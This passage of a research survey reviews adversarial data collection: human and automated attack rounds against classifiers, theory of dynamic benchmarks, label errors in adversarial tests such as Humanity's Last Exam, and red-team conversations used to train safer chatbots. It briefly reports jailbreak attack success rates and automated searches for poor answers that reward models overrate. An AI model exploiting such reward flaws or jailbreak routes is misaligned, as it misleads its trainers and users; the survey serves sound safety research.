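Developers would usually add adversarial data to the data they already have. When Kaushik and colleagues did this, RoBERTa kept its advantage on the adversarial tests. On the twelve other datasets, it averaged about the same with the random questions (47.0) as with the standard ones (47.7). Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its average from 46.6 to 42.2. Adding the questions that had fooled ELECTRA instead raised the average to 48.3, but adding the matching standard questions raised it further, to 49.9.

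BERT shows how much the choice of baseline matters. With the original data alone, it averages 20.2 on the twelve datasets, and adding the questions that fooled it raises the average to 29.3. A study without a comparison group could have reported this as a nine-point gain in generalisation. But adding the same number of standard questions raises it to 35.4. (The corresponding figures for ELECTRA are unreliable, since most of those in the published table repeat BERT's, apparently by mistake.)

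The experiment covers one round of attacks, using short passages and models from 2018 to 2020. It doesn't test what happens when researchers retrain the model and writers attack it again.

### Four rounds against hate speech

The most favourable results come from hate-speech detection. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) started with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 messages from eleven public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then tried to fool it over four rounds and produced 41,255 entries. Unlike the writers in the dialogue-safety study, they looked for false alarms as well as missed abuse.

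The task changed between rounds. In the first, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier. In the second, they received a list of constructions known to confuse hate speech classifiers, and in the last two they took inspiration from real hate sites. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of the others, edited just enough to reverse the label. An attack on Muslims might become "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's answers.

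The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, because the annotators grew more skilled. But the later rates could also be lower because the edits were not direct attacks.

They also tested the classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short entries that other researchers had grouped into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability, such as recognising that a negated insult isn't hateful. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the one attacked in the last round, which had trained on three rounds of new data. That last classifier was right on 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones. Google's Perspective, the best system in an earlier comparison, had reached 77% overall and labelled only 48% of the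 harmless entries correctly.

HateCheck isn't fully independent of the training data. As Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge, the list they gave annotators in round two covers weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests for, and 21 entries match the suite when case and punctuation are ignored. A high score also shows only that a classifier lacks certain known weaknesses, not how well it handles the mix of messages on a real website.

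It is also hard to know which part of the procedure caused the improvement. The table shows how the classifiers attacked in each round scored on the test sets from the first and last rounds. The scores are F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| Trained on | Round 1 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| Public data, round 1 | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| Public data, rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 74.8 |
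| Public data, rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 74.9 |

Training on the first round's data more than doubled the score on similar attacks but did not improve the score on the fourth round's attacks. Almost all of the improvement on round four came from adding the second round's data, and training on that data alone works nearly as well as training on all the data together. The second round introduced the edits, the list of weaknesses and an even balance of hateful and harmless entries, any of which could explain the improvement. Nobody had the same annotators write examples without a classifier to fool, so some of the improvement may come from replacing mediocre public data with expert writing.

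### The emoji attack

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) took a classifier trained on all four rounds and had ten trained annotators attack it again, this time requiring an emoji in every entry. The annotators' success rate rose by 35 points to over 60%, higher than in the first round against text.

Four rounds of attacks had not prepared the classifier for a kind of writing that earlier attackers had rarely used. It recognised 33% of hateful sentences in which an emoji replaced the name of a group, and 3% of those in which emoji replaced both the group and the verb or insult. A different model design may account for some of the jump in the success rate, but it is fairly clear from these two figures that the main cause was the unfamiliar writing.

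Retraining on only about 2,000 new examples fixed much of this in one round. The annotators' success rate fell by 24 points, and the classifier's F1 on emoji entries rose from 0.49 to 0.77. The next round lowered the success rate by just one more point, and further training data did not improve F1. Performance on the earlier text-only tests fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84.

Kirk and colleagues had also built a functional test suite, HatemojiCheck, with 3,930 cases. The classifier's accuracy on it was 78% before the three emoji rounds, then 88%, 87% and 87% after the first, second and third. The same team wrote the suite and then set out to correct the weaknesses it had exposed, so this is weaker evidence than a test from outsiders. The suite also includes harmless sentences. After the first and second rounds, the classifier still labeled more than half of the plain statements, such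 as "My new manager is a woman", as hateful.

### Would the edits have been enough?

Half of the emoji entries were label-flipping edits, as in the last three text rounds. Researchers have also tested such edits without anyone trying to fool a model.

Early results looked good. In their 2019 work on edits, Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on ordinary film reviews. It labelled 79.3% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of reviews that workers had edited to reverse the sentiment. A network trained only on edited reviews labelled 89.1% of edited reviews correctly, but only 62.5% of ordinary ones. Training on both gave 81.7% on ordinary reviews and 92.0% on edited ones. However, the combined training set was larger, and the edited test reviews closely resembled half of it.

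Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 NLI pairs, made up of 1,700 SNLI originals and edited versions of them, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The edits gave no advantage on MNLI, whose texts come from other sources. Adding the edits did help compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone, as more data usually does.

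On one test, RoBERTa did worse when trained with the edits than when trained on the originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the meaning unchanged but can mislead a model that associates negation with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association. They also found that the edited data was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs.

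*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation for such failures. An edit shows a model that the changed words matter. If editors tend to change the same few things, other reliable clues stay the same in both versions, and the model can learn to ignore them. Suppose everyone reverses a film review by swapping "wonderful" for "terrible" and leaves in "I walked out halfway through". That sentence now appears under both labels, although it is a perfectly good sign of a bad review. (A careful editor would have changed it too.)

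More varied edits should then work better, and some evidence supports this. *CORE* (2022) used a language model to write edits based on retrieved passages, and reports better results than competing methods on data from other sources, in both NLI and sentiment analysis. The generated edits didn't always reverse the label as intended. Later work such as *iFlip* (2026) also uses language models to write the edits, and evaluates the resulting classifiers partly on human-written edits.

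In NLI, edits helped performance on other sources no more than the same amount of ordinary data did. The adversarial questions in the randomised experiment had much the same limitation. Edits alone therefore probably don't explain the hate-speech results.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The hate-speech classifiers started from public data with obvious gaps, and almost any careful new data could have filled some of them. In the randomised experiment, adversarial data also improved BERT. It looks bad there only because data from another group of writers improved BERT more.

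The tests also differed. HateCheck and HatemojiCheck cover known difficulties, much like those the annotators exploited, whereas most of the twelve question-answering datasets contain questions that nobody wrote to fool a model. Neither hate-speech study reports how the retrained classifiers did on ordinary posts. The closest evidence is from the dialogue-safety study, where scores on Wikipedia comments fell with every round.

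Beat the AI also studied question answering and reported gains on outside data, but its results mostly match the randomised experiment's on the tests they share. In both, training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa a great deal on DROP, hurt it on SQuAD and had mixed results on Natural Questions. In the randomised experiment, the random questions made no difference on Natural Questions, while those that had fooled BERT lowered the score by six points. Kaushik and colleagues tested nine further datasets, and most of the losses were on those.

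The amount of ordinary data probably matters too. In Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI, adversarial examples did not harm ordinary performance when they were a small part of the training data. Most of the examples in Adversarial NLI were also failed attempts to fool the model, so they resemble the random questions more than the successful ones. In the randomised experiment, the questions that lowered RoBERTa's average made up a third of the mixture, and all of them were successful. No study varied the amount of ordinary data and the share of successful attempts separately, so this explanation is only plausible.

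How much a loss of accuracy on ordinary data matters depends on who will use the system. People who post abuse change their spelling, wording and symbols when a filter catches them, so a moderation system needs to resist written attacks. Most people who ask a search engine when a novel came out aren't trying to fool it, so a developer gains little by giving up accuracy on such questions. But moderation systems also process many harmless messages, and errors on those affect people who weren't attacking the system, such as someone flagged for mentioning that their new manager is a woman.

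## Do many more rounds keep helping?

The randomised question-answering experiment had one round of attacks, and most other studies stopped after three or four. Wallace and colleagues suspected that this was too few to cover most of a task, so they ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, the longest study of its kind at the time.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The study used only ten paragraphs as premises and ran three conditions in parallel. In one, people wrote hypotheses without a model. In another, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same. In the third, they tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. The fixed model makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of updating it.

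Each condition produced 550 hypotheses per round and 11,000 in total. That is about 1,100 per paragraph, whereas Adversarial NLI collected roughly 15 training examples per passage over its three rounds. The main test was the set of about 1,000 examples that NLI researchers had written without a model.

For the first four rounds, the standard data produced the best model. The updated-model condition then moved ahead, and by round 20 a RoBERTa model trained on its examples labelled 84.4% of the test examples correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%, so the updated-model data closed a bit more than a third of the gap between the standard model and people.

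If this experiment had stopped after three rounds, standard data would have looked better. Earlier studies may also have stopped too soon, but their rounds were much larger. Four rounds here produced 2,200 hypotheses, while the first round of Adversarial NLI alone had more than seven times as many training examples. So the crossover here doesn't show that the benefit generally starts at round five. When it starts may depend more on how thoroughly the writers have covered each paragraph, or on how often the model changes.

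Wallace and colleagues attribute the late advantage to differences in the examples. Those from the updated-model condition were harder than those from the standard one, with more varied words and sentence structures and fewer annotation artifacts. This is probably because writers can't keep reusing a trick once retraining has fixed the weakness it exploits. But the three differences occurred together, so it's unclear which of them improved the model.

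The advantage was smaller when the researchers used the same data to train ALBERT, another pretrained model. It scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with examples written against the fixed model and 85.8% with examples written against the updated one. The 2.7-point gain from standard to updated is about half of RoBERTa's, so part of RoBERTa's gain may be specific to the kind of model the writers attacked. ALBERT with standard data also came within 1.3 points of RoBERTa with the best adversarial data, so switching models helped almost as much as changing how people wrote the examples.

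The adversarial data did not improve results on two outside tests: the part of MNLI with unfamiliar genres, and HANS, which checks whether a model wrongly assumes that a hypothesis is true because it shares words with the premise. A likely reason is that the eleven thousand sentences were about only ten paragraphs, and so many sentences can cover those paragraphs very well but teach little about other kinds of writing. An adversarial example also cost about twice as much as a standard one, so the same budget would have bought a larger standard dataset.

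### What can the rounds guarantee?

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether more rounds must keep improving models even under ideal conditions. They write about benchmarks, but they judge the process by the models it produces, so their results are also relevant to training.

Let *D* be the distribution of all the inputs that matter, and *D*<sub>0</sub> the standard data with which the researchers begin. Each round *t* has three steps:

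1. Researchers train a model *h<sub>t</sub>* on the current data *D<sub>t</sub>*. The model gets at most a share *ε* of this data wrong.
2. Writers find all the inputs in *D* that *h<sub>t</sub>* gets wrong, in the proportions in which they occur there. These errors form a new distribution, written with a bar.
3. Researchers mix the original data with all the errors found so far:

$$D_{t+1}=\text{mix}(D_0,\bar D_0,\bar D_1,\ldots,\bar D_t)$$

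After the last round, all the models vote on each input. The basic results assume that every label is correct, that data is unlimited and that some model of the chosen type could answer everything correctly. Real writers and real data fall far short of these assumptions, which makes a negative result more convincing.

If training were perfect and *ε* were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's error. Any input would then fool at most one model, so a majority vote among three would always be right.

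With imperfect training, three rounds still help. Suppose for simplicity that *D*<sub>0</sub> is the same as *D*. The first model gets at most *ε* of all inputs wrong. These errors make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can get at most 2*ε* of them wrong, even if it makes no other mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2*ε*² of all inputs. The same reasoning gives 3*ε*² for the first and third models and 6*ε*² for the second and third. A vote among three fails only if at least two are wrong, so its error is at most 11*ε*². (If *D*<sub>0</sub> differs from *D*, the bound has an extra term that grows with the difference.)

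If *ε* is 1%, the guaranteed error is 0.11%, a large improvement. If *ε* is 5%, the guaranteed error is 2.75%. Above about 9%, 11*ε*² is larger than *ε*, so the guarantee is worthless.

Progress of this kind may stop after three rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases where the vote still gets at least *ε*²/8 of the inputs wrong.

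### How an old error can come back

A small version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 800 equally common kinds of input, and training allows a model to get up to 10% of its data wrong.

The first model fails on kinds 1 to 20, which make up 2.5% of all inputs. Writers find all 20. The second model learns kinds 2 to 20 but still fails on kind 1, and it also fails on kinds 21 to 39. Half of its training data is the original data, and it gets 2.5% of that wrong. The other half is the first model's errors, and it gets 5% of those wrong (one kind in 20). Its overall error on the training data is 3.75%, well within the allowance.

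The next 18 models can follow the same pattern, each failing on kind 1 and 19 new kinds. After writers have attacked 20 models, the training data consists of 21 equal parts, namely the original data and 20 batches of errors. Now the next model can get the entire first batch wrong again:

| Part of the training data | Contribution to the model's error |
|---|---|
| First batch, all of it wrong | 4.8% |
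| The other 19 batches, where it fails only on kind 1 | 4.5% |
| Original data | 0.1% |
| Total | 9.4% |

The model gets kinds 2 to 20 wrong again, though every model since the second had handled them correctly. Its training data includes examples of all of them, but they make up so little of it that the model can get them wrong and stay within the 10% limit. Later models can get the other old batches wrong in turn, and each will still get 2.5% of all inputs wrong, just like the first.

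All of the models fail on kind 1, but only a few fail on any one of the other kinds. A vote therefore corrects most of these errors but is always wrong on one input in 800 (0.125%, or *ε*²/8). The vote reaches that error rate with three models and never improves. Developers usually deploy the latest model instead of a vote among all the old ones, and in this example the latest model is no better overall than the ones before it.

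This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't establish how often anything like it happens, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the process without human writers. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and part of SNLI, and kept only the examples that a small neural network had already labelled correctly, so that a network of that design could get a perfect score. Each round, they trained a new network, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones had got wrong. They ran this 100 times on the photos and 50 times on SNLI, for 20 rounds or more. On average, the error of the networks' combined vote levelled off above zero on both datasets.

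The runs that ended badly tended to resemble the worst case, in which early networks share errors that the vote cannot correct. The correlation between this resemblance and the final error was 0.46 for the photos, measured at round four, and 0.68 for SNLI, measured at round six. The vote's error in those rounds hardly predicted how a run would end. These results support the explanation, but the networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in a large RoBERTa model.

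### Wrong labels and a more elaborate design

Label errors make matters worse. Suppose that 10% of inputs have random labels and that *ε* is 1%. Any model will disagree with about half of the random labels, so 5% of all inputs will wrongly look like errors, compared with about 1% that are real errors. Roughly five out of six examples in the first batch will be noise. After the researchers mix that batch equally with the original data, almost half of the next model's training data will have random labels. Having other people check the examples helps to the extent that they discard inputs without a clear answer.

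Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. Researchers run three rounds and combine the three resulting models by voting. Writers then try to fool this combined model, and researchers add the examples it gets wrong to the data for another three-round run. After the third run, researchers combine the three combined models by another vote.

This lowers the guaranteed error to a multiple of *ε*³, which no single chain of rounds can guarantee in the worst case. The researchers prove that *ε*⁴ is impossible in general, though they had hoped for it because each layer might square the error. The multiple in their proof is 543, so the new guarantee is better than 11*ε*² only if *ε* is below about 2%. The design also takes nine rounds of collection, which must run one after another because writers in separate runs might find the same weaknesses. The final system has to run nine models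 for every answer.

Another alternative is to have each new model correct a growing combination of the earlier ones, as in the standard technique of boosting. In theory, the combination's error can shrink to zero. But one version of this method is too slow when there are many possible inputs, and the other requires calculations over all of them.

### Why the experiment and the theory differ

The theory guarantees gains only in the first three rounds, and there may be none afterwards. In the experiment, adversarial data was behind for the first four rounds and pulled ahead later. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a round means something different in each. In a round of the theory, writers find every error the current model makes. In a round of the experiment, they wrote 550 sentences, including ones that failed to fool the model, and must have missed many errors. Twenty rounds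 of the experiment may uncover fewer errors than one round in the theory, so the experiment can't show whether progress would eventually stall. The theorem shows only that a stall is possible.

Retraining on all the earlier data, as researchers did for Adversarial NLI, doesn't avoid the problem, because the models in the theory are already retrained this way. Changing the proportions doesn't help either, since the result holds for any weights.

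The weaker assumption is that *ε* stays the same in every round. In the worked example, the model brings back old errors by making mistakes on its own training data. A large pretrained model can often fit a modest fine-tuning set almost perfectly, so it is much less able to bring back errors this way. Its remaining errors are mostly on inputs it hasn't seen, and the theory doesn't cover learning from limited samples. A fixed *ε* also doesn't account for switching to a better model between rounds, as Nie and colleagues did when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa.

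Adversarial NLI and the hate-speech study show little of this kind of forgetting, since data from later rounds improved scores on first-round attacks in both. But both studies were short, and in the theory, old errors return only after many rounds.

The theory's assumption about writers is also wrong, but in a way that makes progress harder. Real writers repeat themselves and overlook errors, so a weakness can remain because nobody tested for it.

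### Longer runs with machine attackers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the long experiment using human writers and newer language models. Recent work with many rounds uses automated attacks, which are easy to repeat but may not change tactics as people do.

*EvoDefense* (2026) tests a chatbot defence that adapts to attacks over one, two, five or ten rounds. The second round helped most. On Qwen-7B-chat, a small chatbot, the success rate of an attack method called PAIR fell from 8.1% after one round to 2.8% after two. On a Llama 3 model, it fell from 5.9% to 2.8%. More than two to five rounds often brought no further gain, and the success rate of one attack on Qwen rose from 4.4% after two rounds to 6.6% after five. At rates this low, some of these changes could be due to chance.

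*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. An automated attacker looks for poor answers that get high scores. The researchers add about 1,000 of them to the training data, each paired with a better answer, then train a new reward model from scratch on all the data collected so far. After two rounds, the attack no longer works. This shows that the model is robust to that attack procedure, but a person whose usual approach stopped working could try another.

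*ABot-ER* (2026) describes a model for reasoning about physical tasks whose training data went through six rounds of revision without human adversaries. The released version scored 0.93 points higher than the sixth-round model at locating objects and the ways one can use them, but 3.96 points lower at organising long sequences of actions. The developers had changed the training procedure as well as the data, so the trade-off can't be attributed to the repeated revisions alone.

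## What errors and biases does adversarial collection bring into the data?

More rounds of collection help only if the new examples are sound. An example may fool a model because the model lacks a skill, because the example exploits a quirk specific to that model, or because the official answer is wrong. Selecting the model's errors brings in all three kinds. The data also depends on who the writers are and what they choose to write about.

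### Is the test unfair to the attacked model?

A test made of one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, asked whether it also distorts comparisons among other models. They needed many tests, each aimed at a different model, and human writers would have cost too much, so they mainly used AFLite, the program that deletes the examples simple classifiers can predict. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the adversary that determines which test examples to delete, then scored all 18 on the rest.

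Stronger adversaries generally left harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples that the strongest adversary left, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking also changed from one adversary to the next, even among models unrelated to the adversary. Noise probably explains some of this, since the scores are so close together that a few answers can move a model several places. Noise less easily explains why nearly every model fell in the ranking, and none rose, when the adversary was a separately trained copy of the same pretrained model.

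There is less evidence on tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance and the largest ones did better, but RoBERTa, which the writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. In the original study, BERT also beat RoBERTa on round 2 before either model had trained on that round's examples. A leaderboard based on that test would have ranked BERT above RoBERTa, although RoBERTa beats BERT on all four ordinary datasets that Phang and colleagues used.

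The distortion is limited because models share many weaknesses, so examples that fool one model will often fool others. Williams and colleagues trained five newer models on Adversarial NLI and found that the models' answers correlated more strongly with one another (0.54 to 0.65) than with the correct answers (0.36 to 0.47).

Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models rather than judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model its writers attacked. They also suggest combining several kinds of adversary, which costs more. A simpler precaution is to leave the attacked model and closely related models out of the ranking.

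### Models that learn the writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied how much a dataset depends on the people who wrote it. They used three standard datasets: MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people wrote most of the questions in the two multiple-choice sets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

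When the researchers told a BERT model who had written each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose on CommonsenseQA, but that could be due to chance. The writer's identity therefore helps to predict the answer, and a model can often identify the writer from the text alone. BERT identified the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, though its scores on MNLI were below 0.5.

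They then tested BERT on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The results on the other two datasets were mixed.

A drop like this could also mean that those people wrote harder questions. To check, the team took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty alone did not explain the drop. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because 380 people had written that dataset and no one had written a large share of it.

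Nobody who wrote examples for these datasets was trying to fool a model, and it isn't obvious whether doing so would make the problem worse. Retraining the model between rounds makes old tricks less useful, but within a round, a writer who finds a trick that works has good reason to repeat it, as many of DynaSent's writers did. Projects that rely on trained annotators also tend to have few of them. In the four-round hate-speech study, annotators wrote about 2,000 entries each on average.

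Geva and colleagues recommend using different people to write the training and test sets, and checking during collection how well a model does on examples from new writers. Adversarial NLI used separate writers for part of its test set. Separating writers doesn't remove habits they all share, such as those they pick up from the instructions.

### What the examples are about

Writers trying to fool a model choose their subjects to do so. The linguist who hand-coded Adversarial NLI for Williams and colleagues used 40 types of inference, and assigned a type to an example only if a person would need that inference to reach the label. Some of these types are rare in ordinary reading. One example requires noticing that the initials of Margaret Astrid Lindholm Ogden can be rearranged to spell "loam". This kind of wordplay became more common after the first round, and debatable claims were three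 times as common in the third round as in the first.

In the hand-coded examples, the kind of inference is also related to the correct label. The table gives the share of examples of each kind whose correct label is neutral, calculated from the published counts. If the kind of inference and the label were unrelated, every share would be about a third.

| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
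|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 17% | 21% | 24% |
| Word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| Outside knowledge or plausibility | 54% | 48% | 47% |

A model could use this as a shortcut by guessing neutral when the hypothesis describes something plausible that the passage doesn't mention, and avoiding neutral when it makes a claim about a date. This may be one of the cues that hypothesis-only models pick up from Adversarial NLI, but the hand-coding can't establish that. It also can't show that trying to fool a model caused the pattern, because nobody coded a standard dataset in the same way. The randomised question-answering experiment is better evidence that attacking a model changes what people write, since writers who attacked BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people than those who didn't.

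Small differences in these figures mean little. In the published version of the study, a second expert coded 300 examples and agreed with the first on 72% of the decisions about broad categories, where Williams and colleagues put chance at 50%. (An earlier version gave 92%.)

Collectors can correct some of this as they go. If they count the combinations of content and label during a round, they can ask for the missing ones, such as neutral sentences about numbers. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight in training to the kinds of text that teach a skill the model lacks.

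### Why selecting errors concentrates bad labels

The theory of repeated rounds showed that wrong labels can make up most of a model's apparent errors. Their share depends on how good the model is.

Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong label and that the model never matches a wrong label by chance. All of these submissions look like model errors. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, it also makes real errors on a tenth of the other 95%, which is 9.5% of all submissions. The apparent errors come to 14.5%, and about a third of them are bad labels. The share grows as the model improves:

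| Model's true accuracy | Real errors on correctly labelled items | Apparent errors | Share that are bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28.5% | 33.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 9.75% | 51% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 5.95% | 84% |

Bad labels make up a larger share of the apparent model errors in the last row than in the first because the model has fewer real errors to find, even though the writers are no more careless.

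*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for the accuracy that researchers will observe when people judge a model's answers imperfectly:

$$r = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

where *a* is the true accuracy, *s* is the chance that people accept a right answer and *f* is the chance that they accept a wrong one. In the example, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is zero, so a model that is right 99% of the time appears to be right about 94% of the time. Researchers who know *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true accuracy. But this only corrects the average. It doesn't identify the bad examples, so it can't clean a training set.

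In Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed about 62% of apparent model errors in round 1, but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Better models made real errors harder for writers to find, so confirmed errors fell by more than half as a share of all submissions. Apparent errors that failed the check fell only from about 11% of submissions to between 8% and 9%. Not all the examples that failed had wrong labels, since checkers make mistakes too.

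Checking removed most of the bad labels. Williams and colleagues' linguist thought 2% to 3% of the confirmed labels were wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share of the confirmed examples allow more than one answer. For instance, one passage says that *Henry V* is a British television film from 2012, and the hypothesis says that it is seven years old this year. The right label depends on when someone reads the sentence and on the month of the first broadcast.

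Some labels become wrong over time. One writer used the fact that two horror films called *Toolbox Murders* came out in 1978 and 2004, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The model labeled this a contradiction, and two people confirmed that the statement was true. It was true in 2019, but a model that uses today's date and correctly answers "contradiction" will lose a point.

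More labels per example help separate mistakes from real disagreement. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite with a stronger adversary kept more of the SNLI and MNLI examples on which the five original annotators had disagreed. They couldn't tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for them and scoring models on how well they predict the split in people's answers. DynaSent's test sets leave out examples that annotators disagreed on, which gives cleaner labels but loses much of the ambiguity in language.

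### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem affects tests for the strongest models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked experts around the world for difficult questions with short, checkable answers, mostly on academic subjects. They rejected any question that leading language models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training then commented on the remaining questions, and organisers and other experts approved the final set. The public version has 2,500 questions, and after its release the organisers invited the public to report mistakes.

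The rule lets in both hard questions and questions whose official answer is wrong. For example, one question in the test concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model accepts a word if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because of tiny rounding differences between computer chips' calculations. The theoretical answer is exactly 100%, so a model that gave it would have been marked wrong.

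Several independent audits reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues then rechecked the whole set at Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because nobody available could settle them. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

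The table shows accuracy before and after the revisions for models from late 2025 and early 2026. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
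| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on the full set are about a quarter as large as those on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the questions in this comparison had a changed question or answer. Even a low error rate among the original submissions could produce a share this large. If 5% of submissions had been faulty, and the models had answered 85% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones correctly, faulty questions would have made up about 26% of those that fooled the models, before any review.

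After the revisions, every model did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. This suggests that many of the changed questions were fairly easy and had passed the filter only because of their mistakes. The gains may also be exaggerated, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find errors and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the process could still have favoured answers that models tend to give.

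The mistakes lowered every score by about 8 to 12 points but didn't change the order of the models, apart from breaking a tie. They also affected conclusions about confidence. Phan and colleagues reported that the models they tested were often confident and wrong, with calibration errors (the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right) above 70%. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions and from 45 to 36 on the full set. Some of its apparent overconfidence was justified, because the official key had marked correct answers as wrong.

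### Requiring that people can answer

A question that models fail and people answer correctly is unlikely to have a wrong label. AdvScore, the measure that Sung and colleagues used to track how adversarial datasets age, applies this idea to each question. It estimates the chance that a given person or model will answer correctly:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}}$$

where *β* is the answerer's skill, *θ* is the question's difficulty and *γ* is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. The score depends mainly on the gap between skilled people and skilled models. If the official answer is wrong, people will appear to fail as well, so the gap will be small.

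Ambiguous questions also tend to score low. For example, the answer to "What is a capital of Georgia?" could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Skill doesn't help anyone guess which one the writer meant, so *γ* is close to zero, everyone's estimated chance of answering correctly is about 50%, and there is no gap.

AdvScore's penalty for disagreement among experts does little here, because it compares their estimated chances of answering correctly, not their actual answers. For the Georgia question, these chances are all about 50%, so the penalty is close to zero. The penalty is larger when a question separates strong experts from weaker ones, even though that is a desirable quality in a test question. In the published results, the two datasets that separate answerers best have the highest average penalties, 0.08 and 0.11, compared with 0.01 and 0.03 for the other two. AdvScore catches bad questions mainly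 through the gap between people and models.

Sung and colleagues also built a dataset, AdvQA. In early trials, crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?", so the team recruited experienced trivia writers instead. These writers produced 399 questions while watching several models' answers. An expert editor removed or repaired the weak ones, and eight teams of trivia experts then played against the models and reported any question they thought was badly written. 182 questions remained, all with a positive AdvScore. The dataset averaged 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* and −0.07 for the fact-checking claims in FM2.

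This method needs many human answers, 1,839 from 172 people for AdvQA alone. It is also hard to apply to Humanity's Last Exam, because few people can answer any given question. A sound question could get a low score there because most people find it as hard as the models do. Only specialists checking the answers can find the bad labels in such a test.

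## How are human red-team conversations used to train harmless language models?

Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable replies and many bad ones, so people have to judge the replies instead of checking them against a correct label. Attacks also run over several turns, so each reply has to be judged in context. In the 2019 dialogue-safety study, attackers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss, but here they try to make the chatbot write such messages or help with something harmful.

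For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook had crowd workers hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and try to steer them into unsafe replies. The team used the resulting dataset of 5,784 conversations, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, to train a classifier that screens a chatbot's replies. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta later used similar conversations to train the chatbots themselves.

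### What the attackers are told to do

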